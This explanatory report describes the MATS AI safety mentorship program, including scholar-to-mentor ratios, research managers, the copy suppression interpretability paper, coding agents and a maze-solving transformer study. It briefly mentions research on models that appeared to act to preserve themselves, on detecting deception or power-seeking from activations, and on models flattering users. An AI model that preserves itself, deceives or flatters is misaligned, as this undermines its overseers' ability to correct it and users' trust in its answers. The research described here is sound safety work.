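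MATS has since moved partway toward asking everyone for work samples. For winter 2027, it gave applicants in empirical research one or two standard assessments of research taste and coding before mentors saw their applications. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. People without the usual background can also get in this way. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by someone who had no machine learning experience on their resume and joined the OpenAI safety team's stream in autumn 2026.

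### The cost to applicants

Applicants do Nanda's first task unpaid, and most don't get a place. The task takes ten or twelve hours, which are easier to find for a student on vacation than for someone with a job and children. Nanda warned in 2025 that people with full-time jobs might also struggle to make time for the exploration phase, and that its sessions, held in the evening in Britain, were at inconvenient times for people in Asia. The stipend helps with the later weeks, but an employee still has to get two weeks off for the sprint.

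Other mentors' applications could also take a long time. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours in 2024, though its author thought most people spent less. Those hours covered written answers for 13 mentors and interviews with 12, and led to five offers. Nanda's applicants, by contrast, put their hours into a single mentor, which is riskier. He says the task is useful practice whatever the outcome, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career.

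During the training phase, people compete with the colleagues they are learning from. Nanda acknowledged that some found this very stressful, though he thought participants were generally kind and cooperative. In a comment on *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, a reader said they had heard that Nanda's previous winter stream was "particularly cutthroat" because most people didn't go on. The reader also worried that trainees would keep their whole summer free and learn near the end that they had no place, too late to arrange anything else. A few months later, Rocket and colleagues in effect replied that the mentors who made cuts had told trainees their odds beforehand.

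The trainees MATS quotes were positive. Jay Bailey, who did not get through in winter 2022-23, called the training "a great way for me to test my fit in the field" and said it helped clarify whether to pursue interpretability in the long term. Itamar Pres, a trainee in summer 2023, gained confidence in mathematics and experimental design and became more skeptical of results. But MATS chose these testimonials, so they were unlikely to include anyone who felt they had wasted a month. Another 2023 trainee, writing independently, was not very satisfied with the results of their work on how GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, but still called the training a great experience and hoped to reach the research phase next time.

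The auditors' participation is probably better evidence that the teaching was worthwhile, since they joined with no chance of a place. But they apparently skipped the sprint, which took the most time and caused most of the pressure.

Nanda's newer timetable deals with the reader's practical complaint. In summer 2023, the research phase started only ten days after training ended. For summer 2026, Ha said decisions would come in mid-March, with a June 1 start, which left unsuccessful candidates about eleven weeks to find something else for the summer.

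## How many scholars did each mentor supervise, and how much attention did each receive?

A typical MATS mentor supervised two to four scholars at a time, while Nanda usually had eight to ten. In winter 2023-24, the median scholar reported getting about two hours of their mentor's time each week. The number of scholars per mentor has fallen since 2023.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
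|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

One of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 accepted no scholars, so the other 14 averaged 4.3 each. MATS named 23 mentors for the following winter but elsewhere counted 20, perhaps because some shared a stream. The figure of 38 mentors for winter 2024-25 is the sum of MATS's counts for each research area. On its website, MATS rounds that cohort to 80 scholars and 40 mentors, which leaves the ratio of scholars to mentors the same.

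Many mentors now share scholars, so the 2026 figure of nearly one mentor per scholar does not mean that each scholar has their own mentor. MATS describes a "megastream" in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects at the start of the program. Scholars try some out for about a week, and each project then has a primary mentor and sometimes co-mentors. If three mentors supervise one project with two scholars, there are more mentors than scholars, but the scholars share all three.

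### Why the average misleads

Nanda had ten scholars in winter 2023-24. The other mentors had 53 between them, an average of 2.4 or 2.8 each, depending on which count of mentors is right, and some had only one or two.

An average per mentor also understates how many scholars share a mentor, because a few large streams can hold most of a cohort. If one mentor has ten scholars and five others have one each, the average is 2.5 scholars per mentor, but ten of the 15 scholars share their mentor with nine others.

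The same thing happened on a smaller scale in winter 2024-25. Mentors had two scholars on average, but the median scholar was in a stream of three. MATS counted co-mentors as one mentor here, which makes streams look slightly larger. In summer 2024 the median scholar was in a stream of two. Interpretability had 18 scholars for seven mentors in winter 2024-25, or 2.6 each, compared with 1.9 in the other subjects.

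### How MATS divided the places

Because money was short in 2023, MATS's leadership decided how many scholars each mentor would get. They estimated the value of giving each mentor one more scholar, up to the limit that mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a newer mentor got one, but the newer mentor might get a first scholar before the experienced mentor got an eighth.

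Most mentors in winter 2023-24 got fewer scholars than they asked for, though two got more than their own limit. MATS therefore seems to have thought a tenth scholar for Nanda was a better use of money than another scholar for many of the other mentors. Nearly all the mentors said an extra scholar would take time from their own research, and 20% said it would take time from the scholars they already had.

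Far more people wanted to mentor by winter 2024-25, when MATS received 87 applications from prospective mentors. They asked for 223 scholars in total, but MATS planned to accept only 80. Its 12 outside advisors scored the applicants from 1 to 10 and recommended a minimum and an ideal number of scholars for each. Nanda and Sharkey were among the advisors, and MATS disregarded any advisor's rating of themselves.

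MATS generally accepted mentor applicants whose average rating was 7 or higher, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It then set each mentor's number of scholars based on the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from their earlier scholars. Each mentor ranked their candidates. According to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, which describes the summer 2024 round, MATS sent invitations from the top of each list until the places were filled.

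In *MATS is fundraising for Summer 2025 and could support more scholars*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per additional scholar. At that price, the 143 places that mentors requested beyond the planned 80 would have cost about $5 million. This complicates the organizers' early claim that mentors' time was the main constraint. Many people were now offering to mentor, although MATS would not have wanted all of them. The mentors it did want still had limited time. Some accepted fewer scholars than MATS offered them, and the cohort ended up three short of its target.

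### Hours with a mentor

Scholars in winter 2023-24 estimated how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours and the mean was 3.0, so a minority must have received much more than the rest. Some scholars may have counted written messages as well as meetings.

MATS promised less than that, telling applicants for winter 2024-25 to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact on Slack (MATS, 2024). It made the same promise for summer 2026. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a member of the London staff, describes a default of one 30-minute meeting a week. The difference may be because many scholars in London are in the extension phase, when mentors meet them less often.

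Mentors also differed in whether they met scholars individually or in groups, and in how much time they offered beyond an hour. In summer 2026, one mentor in agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety, offered each scholar an hour one-on-one and a two-hour group meeting every week. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now runs an interpretability stream, held a one-hour group meeting and added other conversations when they seemed useful. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to explain networks' behavior mathematically, promised at least an hour and said two or three hours were not uncommon.

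Rocket and colleagues found that the mentors of summer 2023 fell into two groups, one of which spent much more time with scholars than the other. About half the scholars said their mentor discussed only the broad direction of the project, while the other half said their mentor also got involved in how to do the work. The mentors who spent more time with scholars were not necessarily the ones who got involved in carrying out the project.

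For the research phase of January to March 2026, Nanda planned to have about eight scholars working in pairs, with a weekly 1.5-hour check-in for each pair. With eight scholars, the check-ins would take six hours of his week, or 45 minutes per scholar, though each scholar would get 1.5 hours of discussion. Meeting all eight separately for the same length of time would take him 12 hours.

Nanda had nine scholars at once in 2023. If most of them worked in pairs, he had about five projects, which would take ten hours a week at his two hours per project. He told The Inside View that being very extroverted let him "casually have nine mentees in the evenings". The interviewer had heard that a one-hour call with Nanda could easily become two. Nanda recalled that Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, had been happy to take seven people and spend his Fridays on them, which would give each person a little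 over an hour in an eight-hour day.

Nanda spends more than six hours a week on mentoring, because he also supervises people outside the research phase. In summer 2025 he helped eight to ten people who had not got past the exploration phase write papers based on their sprint projects. He also spends some time on the exploration phase.

He thinks a few hours can be enough because research taste takes years to acquire but little time to use. A pair might spend a week gathering evidence that a direction in a model's activations detects lies. A mentor might need only five minutes to ask whether it detects negative words instead, and to suggest an experiment that would tell the two apart, which the pair can spend the next week running.

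### What research managers took over

Mentors could keep to an hour or two partly because MATS staff did some of a supervisor's usual work. In winter 2022-23, MATS introduced a Scholar Support team to coach scholars individually on planning their research and getting unstuck. The coaches did not share these conversations with mentors. Scholars had a reason to hide their difficulties from mentors, who helped decide which scholars would continue to the extension phase. In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 scholars met a coach at least once, but ten scholars used half of the coaching hours.

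Because the conversations were confidential, mentors learned nothing from them. In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. A staff member met each of his scholars every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power it needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. Perez then received a report, which he said was almost as useful as his own individual check-ins.

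MATS adopted this model for most streams that winter and called it research management. Research managers help scholars set goals, settle disputes with their collaborators and prepare for meetings with their mentor. They also tell mentors about problems that scholars have not raised directly. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on the scholars' views.

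In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked in London in 2025 describes meeting each scholar for about 30 minutes a week, then spending about an hour on other work for them, including commenting on drafts, helping with job applications and writing notes for the mentor that left out anything sensitive. That adds up to about 1.5 hours per scholar a week, twice the 45 minutes that Nanda planned. The estimate mostly describes the extension phase, and the follow-up work varied a lot from week to week.

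Other programs divide the work similarly. In 2023, mentors in the ERA fellowship, a program for research on existential risk, provided expertise while research managers oversaw the projects. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by a former manager on another program, gives a manager's typical load as five groups, each with one mentor and three or four participants. Spending 1.5 hours a week on each of those 15 to 20 participants would take a manager 22.5 to 30 hours.

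MATS asked both scholars and mentors what research management had been worth to them in winter 2023-24. Fifty-six scholars answered, and about 15 mentors.

| | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Median grant they would accept instead | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Median increase in what they got done | 10% | 10% |
| Median productive hours gained over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |

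These benefits are modest, and people rarely give reliable answers to hypothetical questions about grants. Comparing the managers with mentors is more informative. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the same help, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would have been willing to replace the manager and would have done the job better.

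MATS also argued that research managers would let mentors take more scholars, since each scholar would need less of the mentor's time. The evidence for this is weak. Four hours over ten weeks is less than half an hour a week, which isn't enough to supervise another person. Most mentors that winter had fewer scholars than they wanted, so money usually limited their streams, rather than time. The argument is stronger for someone like Nanda, who already has many scholars and would otherwise have to follow every delay and disagreement himself.

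It also creates a need for more managers. The former manager who described the typical load cites Kidd as saying that the field is short of them. MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* is for people who will each lead three or four other managers so that the program can keep growing.

### Large streams and small ones

Scholars gave their mentors an average rating of 8.0 out of 10 in summer 2023 and 8.1 the following winter. MATS did not report these ratings by stream size, so the ratings don't show whether scholars in small streams were better off.

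The complaints from winter 2023-24 suggest that a small stream does not guarantee attention. One scholar with two mentors still felt "mostly on my own" because neither gave the research much direction. Another, who worked remotely, met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end and spent most of that time giving updates. A third, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, enjoyed the freedom but wanted more help, and eventually got it from another scholar and a research manager.

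Scholars also got much of the program's value from their peers. That winter, 38% of scholars called mentorship the most valuable part of the program, and half of the rest chose their fellow scholars. Rocket and colleagues found that in summer 2023, scholars who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization tended to credit more of the program's value to their mentor. This suggests that people with fewer connections gained relatively more from their peers and the wider Berkeley community. One scholar from that summer estimated that talking to the others all day helped them find out perhaps three times faster whether an idea was any good.

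This favors large streams to some extent. In a stream of ten, a scholar whose activation patching gives strange results can ask nine people who use the same methods. But a scholar who has a mentor to themselves still shares an office with dozens of others, and in 2023 and 2024 many of those worked on interpretability too. Scholars in small streams therefore get most of the benefit of having peers from the larger cohort.

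Nanda's experience is also a poor guide to what other mentors could manage. His scholars have already completed a two-week sprint with little supervision, and he tells applicants that he expects them to work independently. If a mentor chose ten people from written applications, several would probably need far more than 45 minutes a week. Even Nanda's scholars have to make most daily decisions themselves because his stream is large. This is good practice for someone who already knows how to run an experiment, but a beginner could lose weeks to a mistake that a closer supervisor would have caught on the first day.

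How well a mentor's habits suit a scholar probably matters more than the size of the stream. After summer 2023, MATS began asking mentors to describe on its website how they supervise, so that applicants who wanted close guidance could avoid mentors who wouldn't provide it. A group of mentors at New York University, for example, promised an hour a week for each project, detailed comments on drafts, and Slack replies, usually within two days.

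## What did a scholar's project look like from first idea to paper?

In Nanda's stream, a project usually began as a two-week sprint, continued through the research phase and then often took several more months to become a paper. Nanda divides the work into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it until a hypothesis emerges, testing the hypothesis, and writing up the result. Exploration often takes more than half of the project's time. Newcomers tend to worry when they have no plan at this stage, but Nanda thinks confusion is normal as long as they keep learning. He suggests trying another approach after five hours of learning nothing new, and seriously considering dropping the problem after two days.

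### Common kinds of project

Many early projects explained one behavior of a small model, usually following the example of Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects. By 2025, Nanda thought the field had enough of these studies, and that finding the components responsible for a task no longer justified a paper unless it also revealed something deeper about the model.

Other scholars tested or improved a method. An example Nanda often gives as a warning shows why this is useful. Researchers published a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and believed it worked by adding a meaningful direction to the model's activations. Later work found that a random direction worked just as well if it was large enough to disrupt the model. Two people can run a check like that in a sprint, and the result can change how other researchers use the technique.

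A third kind of project produces a tool or benchmark. For example, Bartosz Cywiński trained models to hide a secret word, which lets other researchers test whether their methods can find it.

Nanda recommends replicating and extending a paper as a first project. He suggests, among others, a study that found a single direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. Repeating this on a newer model is easy because the scholar can reuse the prompts, but looking for a direction that controls some other behavior is harder because the scholar has to build a new dataset. Extending a paper also risks duplicating effort. In the spring 2024 extension phase, some MATS scholars were building on an earlier scholar's research, but nobody had put them in touch with that person.

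More recent projects often start from odd behavior in a large model. Nanda supervised one on models that seemed to act to preserve themselves. The team began by varying the prompts, which explained the behavior so well that they never needed to look at the models' internals.

### Who chose the topic

Rocket and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 scholars in all subjects about how much control they had over their research direction. About a quarter had complete control, about a quarter picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the other half were somewhere in between.

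Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" by taking an idea from a mentor or a published paper, because feedback on a choice of project comes slowly. Someone who writes a faulty experiment finds out within minutes or hours, but a poor decision about which experiment to run next may take weeks to show, and a poor choice of project may take months. A scholar in a ten-week program therefore gets hundreds of chances to practice debugging and perhaps one to practice choosing a problem. Nanda has also noticed that novices often become confident in their own ideas well before they can recognize a bad one.

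Scholars with assigned topics get little practice at choosing one, which is the hardest skill to learn alone. Having the scholar and mentor develop a topic together seems the best compromise, and MATS describes its program this way in 2026.

A mentor also improves the experiments, often by suggesting a mundane explanation of the kind that Nanda says novices overlook. For example, if GPT-2 small can't complete the scholars' sentences without its first MLP layer, that may be because the layer matters for almost every input.

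Scholars' accounts of their mentors' help varied a lot in the summer 2023 survey. One credited their mentor with 70% of the program's value and said they would otherwise have worked on far less promising problems. Another said 20% because the mentor mostly listened, though the mentor also reviewed the team's paper and arranged an outside review. A third mentor's help included getting the team more computing power and access to more models.

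### From research plan to extension

The summer 2023 timetable was as follows. The sprint applied only to Nanda's stream.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Remote training, ending with the research sprint |
| July 10 | Research phase began |
| About early August | Research plan due |
| End of the research phase, about September 1 | Ten-minute talk at a day-long symposium |
| September 18 to January 1 | Extension phase |

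In the research plan, scholars had to name a way AI could cause serious harm, explain how their research would help prevent it, and set out a concrete project. Seven former scholars and a MATS staff member graded the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Scholars lost most of their points on the first two parts. This is unsurprising in interpretability, where someone studying a single attention head has to connect it to a catastrophe through several uncertain steps.

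Some mentors told scholars to put the research first and not spend much time on the plan. But many scholars reused parts of it to apply for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks. When MATS chose scholars for the extension, it considered outside funding, the mentor's endorsement and the plan's grade. It accepted 25 of the 33 who applied for the extension. Sixteen of them worked at LISA in London, two in Berkeley and seven remotely.

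At the symposium, other participants graded the talks on what the scholar had done (50 points), why it mattered (30) and style (20), and the average score was 86. A scholar could give a good ten-minute talk on eight weeks of work without having enough evidence for a paper. At the end of the research phase, 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field.

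Much of the publishable work at MATS came out of the extension that followed the main program. Scholars in the spring 2024 extension said they had only started to build momentum during the ten-week main program and were far from having publishable results. The extension gave them about four months with fewer events and more independence, and research managers made up for some of the time that mentors no longer gave. About a third of the scholars fell short of their goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them. MATS now offers some scholars an extension of six months or more, after a main program of 10 to 12 weeks.

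Conference deadlines gave the extension most of its structure. The 2024 extension began on April 1. Papers were due on May 22 for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and on May 29 for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at another conference, ICML. A scholar who started in January had about four and a half months to produce a NeurIPS paper, including seven weeks of the extension. The workshop was a useful fallback because workshops generally accept shorter and less finished papers. MATS liked the effect of these deadlines enough to consider setting project milestones around conference dates.

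A deadline makes people finish, but it can also make them start writing before they understand their result. Nanda advises sharing a careful negative or inconclusive result if that is what the evidence supports, but a scholar who needs a first publication has a reason to prefer a positive one.

### One project: copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-documented projects from summer 2023. The project began with a pattern in one attention head of GPT-2 small. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, and Arthur Conmy noticed it, and Cody Rushing found it independently while studying how the model compensates when researchers disable some of its components. The three scholars combined their work in one paper. Nanda was the main supervisor, and Thomas McGrath, who had studied the same kind of compensation in other models, also advised them.

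Conmy had already co-written the indirect object study, and McDougall had been teaching interpretability. Rushing, at the University of Texas at Austin, was publishing for the first time. In *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023*, Rushing credits the other two with most of the work and describes being in the right place at the right time. Rushing also thought Nanda's long application had helped, because it showed skills that a resume would not have.

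The head they studied is called 10.7 because it is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. It sits near the end of the model's 12 layers. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because a word that has appeared once in a text often returns. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which lets the model predict "war" instead. The team called this copy suppression.

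The project explained why some heads in the indirect object study lowered the logit of the right name. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the name mover heads predict "Mary". Head 10.7 suppresses that prediction because "Mary" is already in the sentence, as it does with any other copy, but too weakly to change the answer. The same suppression improves the model's predictions on average in ordinary text, where repeating an earlier word is often a mistake.

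### How the team tested the explanation

The team first took examples of real text from the 5% of predictions that head 10.7 improved most. They counted an example as copy suppression if the model was predicting a word already in the text and the head attended to that word and lowered its logit. They found that 80% of the examples met these criteria.

Next they examined the head's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it does with any input. This let them test GPT-2's whole vocabulary without choosing any sentences. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten it suppresses most. Most of the exceptions they list are words like "of" and "the". For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a word, the head attends to that word more than to any other.

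Finally, they removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived:

1. Keep only what the head carries from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. Replace the rest with an average.
2. From what is left, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the word it came from.
3. Compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model.

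In the example, the stripped-down head can still push down "love" after "All's fair in love and", but it can't do anything else. The team compared it with a version of the model in which they had replaced the head's entire direct effect on the output with an average:

share explained = 1 − (change with the stripped-down head) / (change without the head)

They measured change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if removing the head caused an average change of 0.100 and replacing it with the stripped-down version caused a change of 0.023, the stripped-down version would explain 77% of the head's effect, close to the actual result of 76.9%.

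### How much did it explain?

The team's main claim was that copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's role. But other tests in the paper's appendices show that this figure depends heavily on which test is used.

| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Stripped-down head, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Stripped-down head, net change in the model's error | 82% |
| Stripped-down head, size of each change in error, up or down | 45% |
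| Attention calculated only from how strongly the model predicts each word | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections added | 61% |

The second and third rows use the model's error on the word that actually came next. Increases and decreases in error can cancel out in the second row but not in the third, where the share falls to 45%. KL divergence gives little weight to words the model considers unlikely, so it misses some of the head's effect on them.

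The last two rows concern a different weakness. In the main test, the stripped-down head still used the real head's attention, so the team didn't have to explain what determines the strength of that attention. When they tried to calculate it from the predicted word alone, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. Including related words and fitting two adjustments for each word in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

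Head 10.7's score of 76.9% is also less distinctive than it sounds. The team applied the same kinds of stripping to other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, and most of those are not copy suppressors.

The case that head 10.7 mainly suppresses copies is still strong, because evidence from both the weights and real text supports it. McDougall and colleagues knew much less about when and how strongly the head does this, and they acknowledged the gap, but the abstract leaves out how far the number falls under other tests.

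### What remained unexplained

The team didn't know what part of the head's input represents. That part affects the head's attention but doesn't correspond to the predicted word. They also didn't know why such heads form. The heads might keep the model from becoming overconfident, or they might correct crude copying by earlier layers. A third theory relates to GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read words in and to predict them. This can't be the full explanation, because the team found weaker copy suppression in models that use separate matrices. They also found similar heads in the next larger GPT-2 model but did not work out their mechanism.

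Rushing's part of the paper explained some of the compensation that makes patching results hard to interpret. Suppose the name mover heads add 3 to the logit difference and head 10.7 subtracts 1. Disabling the name movers removes the 3, but it also leaves head 10.7 with nothing to suppress, so its −1 disappears and the difference falls by only 2. Head 10.7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of the compensation on these sentences. Backup heads also contributed, and the team could not fully explain what activates them.

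Later research supports the idea that copy suppression is a general mechanism. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), Campregher and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. The attention heads that favored the true answer did so by suppressing copies in general, and strengthening those heads could also suppress correct facts.

### Where the time went

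The scholars did their most productive work in the first two weeks of the program, when they were running experiments and not yet thinking about a paper. They built a web app to browse examples, looked for cases that their stripped-down version of the head handled badly, worked out why, and adjusted it. This led them to discover that the real head also suppresses close relatives of a word, such as "prison" after "prisons". The method was fast, but they were adjusting the test with their hypothesis in mind, which makes the comparison with other heads more important.

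Their biggest mistake was believing for a long time that the head's attention depended mainly on the predicted word. Every experiment they had run agreed with this, and only a direct test showed it was wrong. Separately, Rushing spent almost two weeks on a hypothesis that the results kept failing to confirm. They also thought they switched from rough notes to a formatted paper too early.

They posted the paper in October 2023, a few weeks after the research phase ended, and submitted it to ICLR, another major machine learning conference. *Copy Suppression* also appeared on the NeurIPS program that year.

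### What AI assistants leave for a beginner

By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers that it was a mistake not to use language models for research code. He had noticed a striking improvement in his scholars from one cohort to the next and credited much of it to better AI tools. He still advised people to write their own code first when learning a new library, and to rewrite important experiments by hand if an AI had produced them quickly. He suggested telling the model that someone else had written the work when asking for criticism, because models tend to flatter users.

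Agents have since taken over larger pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents do on the company's research tasks. In October 2026, they completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

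One interpretability experiment takes about two to four hours, and a ten-week project might contain a hundred of them. An AI agent could now probably write much of the code for the copy suppression tests and run them on every head in the model. But if it completes only about half of such tasks unaided, the scholar has to identify the ones it failed.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This leaves beginners with more of the work that Nanda considers slowest to learn, such as choosing a question, deciding what evidence would count against the answer, and knowing when to stop. The copy suppression team's most damaging errors were of this kind, and faster coding would not have prevented them.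 An AI critic might have suggested the missing experiment. In 2025 Nanda doubted that such criticism would work but thought it worth trying, and models have improved a lot since then.

Agents could also make these skills quicker to learn. If an experiment takes an hour instead of a day, a scholar can find out in a few days that an idea is bad and try several projects in the time one used to take. How much agents speed up learning will depend partly on money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. That is more than the $16,000 MATS offered a scholar for the whole main program in 2022.

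## What did part-time, remote and other full-time programs offer?

A place at MATS meant giving up other work for two months or more, and usually moving to Berkeley. Newcomers who couldn't do that could find a supervised project elsewhere. AI Safety Camp, which is older than MATS, and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) ran online and took a few hours a week for about three months. LASR Labs and Pivotal in London and ERA in Cambridge were full-time, but outside the United States. Other options were MARS, also in Cambridge, and the full-time Astra Fellowship.

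These programs cover AI safety in general, so how much interpretability work they offer depends on which projects people volunteer to lead. Of the 14 projects that AI Safety Camp advertised for 2023, only one clearly set out to examine a network's internal workings. About eight of the 29 proposals for 2024 did.

The table gives typical terms. The total hours are approximate, based on a 40-hour full-time week and 13 weeks in three months.

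| Program | Place | Length | Hours a week | Total hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2023 | online | 15 weeks | at least 10 | at least 150 | unconfirmed when applications opened |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | online | 3 months | at least 5 | at least 65 | $1,000, or $1,500 for project leads |
| SPAR | online | 3 months | 5 to 20 | 65 to 260 | none on its earlier site |
| LASR Labs, 2026 | London | 13 weeks | full-time | 520 | £11,000 |
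| ERA, 2026 | Cambridge | 10 weeks | full-time | 400 | "full funding" |
| Pivotal, 2026 | London | 9 weeks | full-time | 360 | £6,000 to £8,000 |

At 40 hours a week, the eight-week research phase of MATS in summer 2023 comes to 320 hours, about five times the minimum commitment at AI Safety Camp in 2024.

The full-time programs also differ in what they expect participants to produce. LASR Labs puts people in teams of three or four under an experienced researcher, and each team has to turn one question into a submitted paper. One of those papers described feature absorption, a way sparse autoencoders fail. Pivotal lets its fellows work alone or together, with support from research managers. ERA has three tracks, and interpretability would belong in technical AI safety.

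### How a part-time project gets started

AI Safety Camp selects project leads first, and the leads then choose their teams. For the 2024 edition, prospective leads submitted proposals by October 6. The organizers commented on the proposals, offered each prospective lead at least one call, and judged the versions revised by November 3. They then published the accepted proposals, and other people applied to the projects they liked. Each lead interviewed applicants and picked a team, and the teams worked from January to April.

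Applicants therefore knew the research question before applying, whereas many MATS applicants chose a mentor first and settled the project later. The organizers let the lead use someone else's idea, as long as the lead understood it and cited the source.

Each team met weekly and messaged between meetings. One member, the coordinator, scheduled the meetings and checked on everyone's progress, which is part of a research manager's job at MATS. The lead did research alongside everyone else. The organizers told leads, "Your project is totally in your hands," and were mostly uninvolved after the start.

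In practice, a team could be loosely organized. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, which covers the 2025 edition, describes a ten-person interpretability team that split into an American and a European group. The Americans mostly ran individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. One of them built artificial data with known true features to test when sparse autoencoders recover them. For someone with ten hours a week, a small individual project with a weekly discussion may work better than a shared project that depends on teammates finishing their parts.

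SPAR works in much the same way, except that the mentor is usually more senior and doesn't have to do any of the research. It asks mentors for two to ten hours a week. In spring 2026, it listed a project by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley. Their mentees were to look for patterns in a model's activations that accompany deception or power-seeking, and use them to stop a harmful action before the model carries it out.

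### How team members become mentors

Participants can also go on to supervise. For 2024, AI Safety Camp considered people qualified to lead a team if they were a year into a doctorate or had completed one AI safety research program, including an earlier camp or MATS. Someone who joined their first team in March 2023 could apply to lead one that October.

After a master's degree in computer science, Víctor Levoso Fernández joined the online training in MATS's mechanistic interpretability stream and began working on projects there. Levoso Fernández then proposed a three- or four-month project for a team of volunteers, similar in length to an AI Safety Camp project. Volunteers needed only basic computer science and some mathematics or machine learning. For the 2024 camp, Levoso Fernández proposed another project, on how models learn to apply facts from their training in new contexts.

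Letting people try leading early matters because experienced mentors were scarce. If each lead takes four people and one of them replaces the lead the next year, the program can keep its size indefinitely without recruiting established researchers. In a discussion with Holton, who had evaluated the camp, another reader argued that the field's growth depends largely on people who can define and lead useful projects, since plenty of competent engineers were already arriving.

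Beginners could end up learning from people who were beginners a year earlier, but SPAR has asked for more experience than that from its mentors. An earlier version of its site invited junior mentors to "try their fit for leading research", but SPAR accepted undergraduates' proposals only in exceptional cases. By 2026, it typically wanted mentors with the experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS scholar.

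### Can a transformer search a maze?

*Understanding Search in Transformers* was the only clear interpretability project at the 2023 camp. Its lead, Michael Ivanitskiy of the Colorado School of Mines, had worked on interpretability at the company Conjecture and was making the project part of a thesis. The team had nine members, including Ivanitskiy.

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* describes an effort to find out whether a transformer that solves mazes searches, meaning that it considers possible future steps before choosing the next one, or relies on shortcuts such as remembered patterns. The paper explains that in some accounts of how AI could go wrong, a model has learned to search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Researchers call this kind of learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Mazes are a convenient place to look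 for one because people understand both the problem and its solutions very well.

The model was trained on mazes written as text, without pictures. Each example listed the pairs of connected squares in random order, then gave the start, the target and the shortest path. Neighbouring squares such as (0,0) and (0,1) had a wall between them unless the list included them as a pair. Every square had its own token, and nothing in the text showed that (0,0) lies next to (0,1), so the model had to learn the geometry from examples.

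In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) focused on two models. The smaller one, with about 1.2 million parameters, was trained only on corridors without forks, and the larger one, with about 9.6 million, was trained on mazes with forks. The larger model found exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6-by-6 mazes. On 7-by-7 mazes with forks, which were denser than any it was trained on, it still reached the target 98.4% of the time, but it usually went through walls to get there and kept to the open routes in fewer than 30% of cases.

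The team used linear probes, the simple classifiers that ARENA now teaches, to find out whether the larger model had a map of the maze. They took the activations only at the marker after which the model starts writing the path, and trained one probe for each side of each square to predict whether there was a wall. Probes on the best models averaged above 90% accuracy, usually at the second layer, and those on the larger model were the most accurate.

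Some of that accuracy is trivial, because 24 of the 144 such sides in a 6-by-6 maze are outer walls that are always there. Without those, an average of 90% would drop to 88%. This is still far better than guessing, because in a maze with only one route between any two squares, always answering "no wall" would be right for 58% of the inner sides. So information about almost the whole maze was present in the activations for one token.

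The team also looked for components that might follow a path. In the smaller model they found an attention head that attended mainly to squares one open step away from the current position. They named it an adjacency head.

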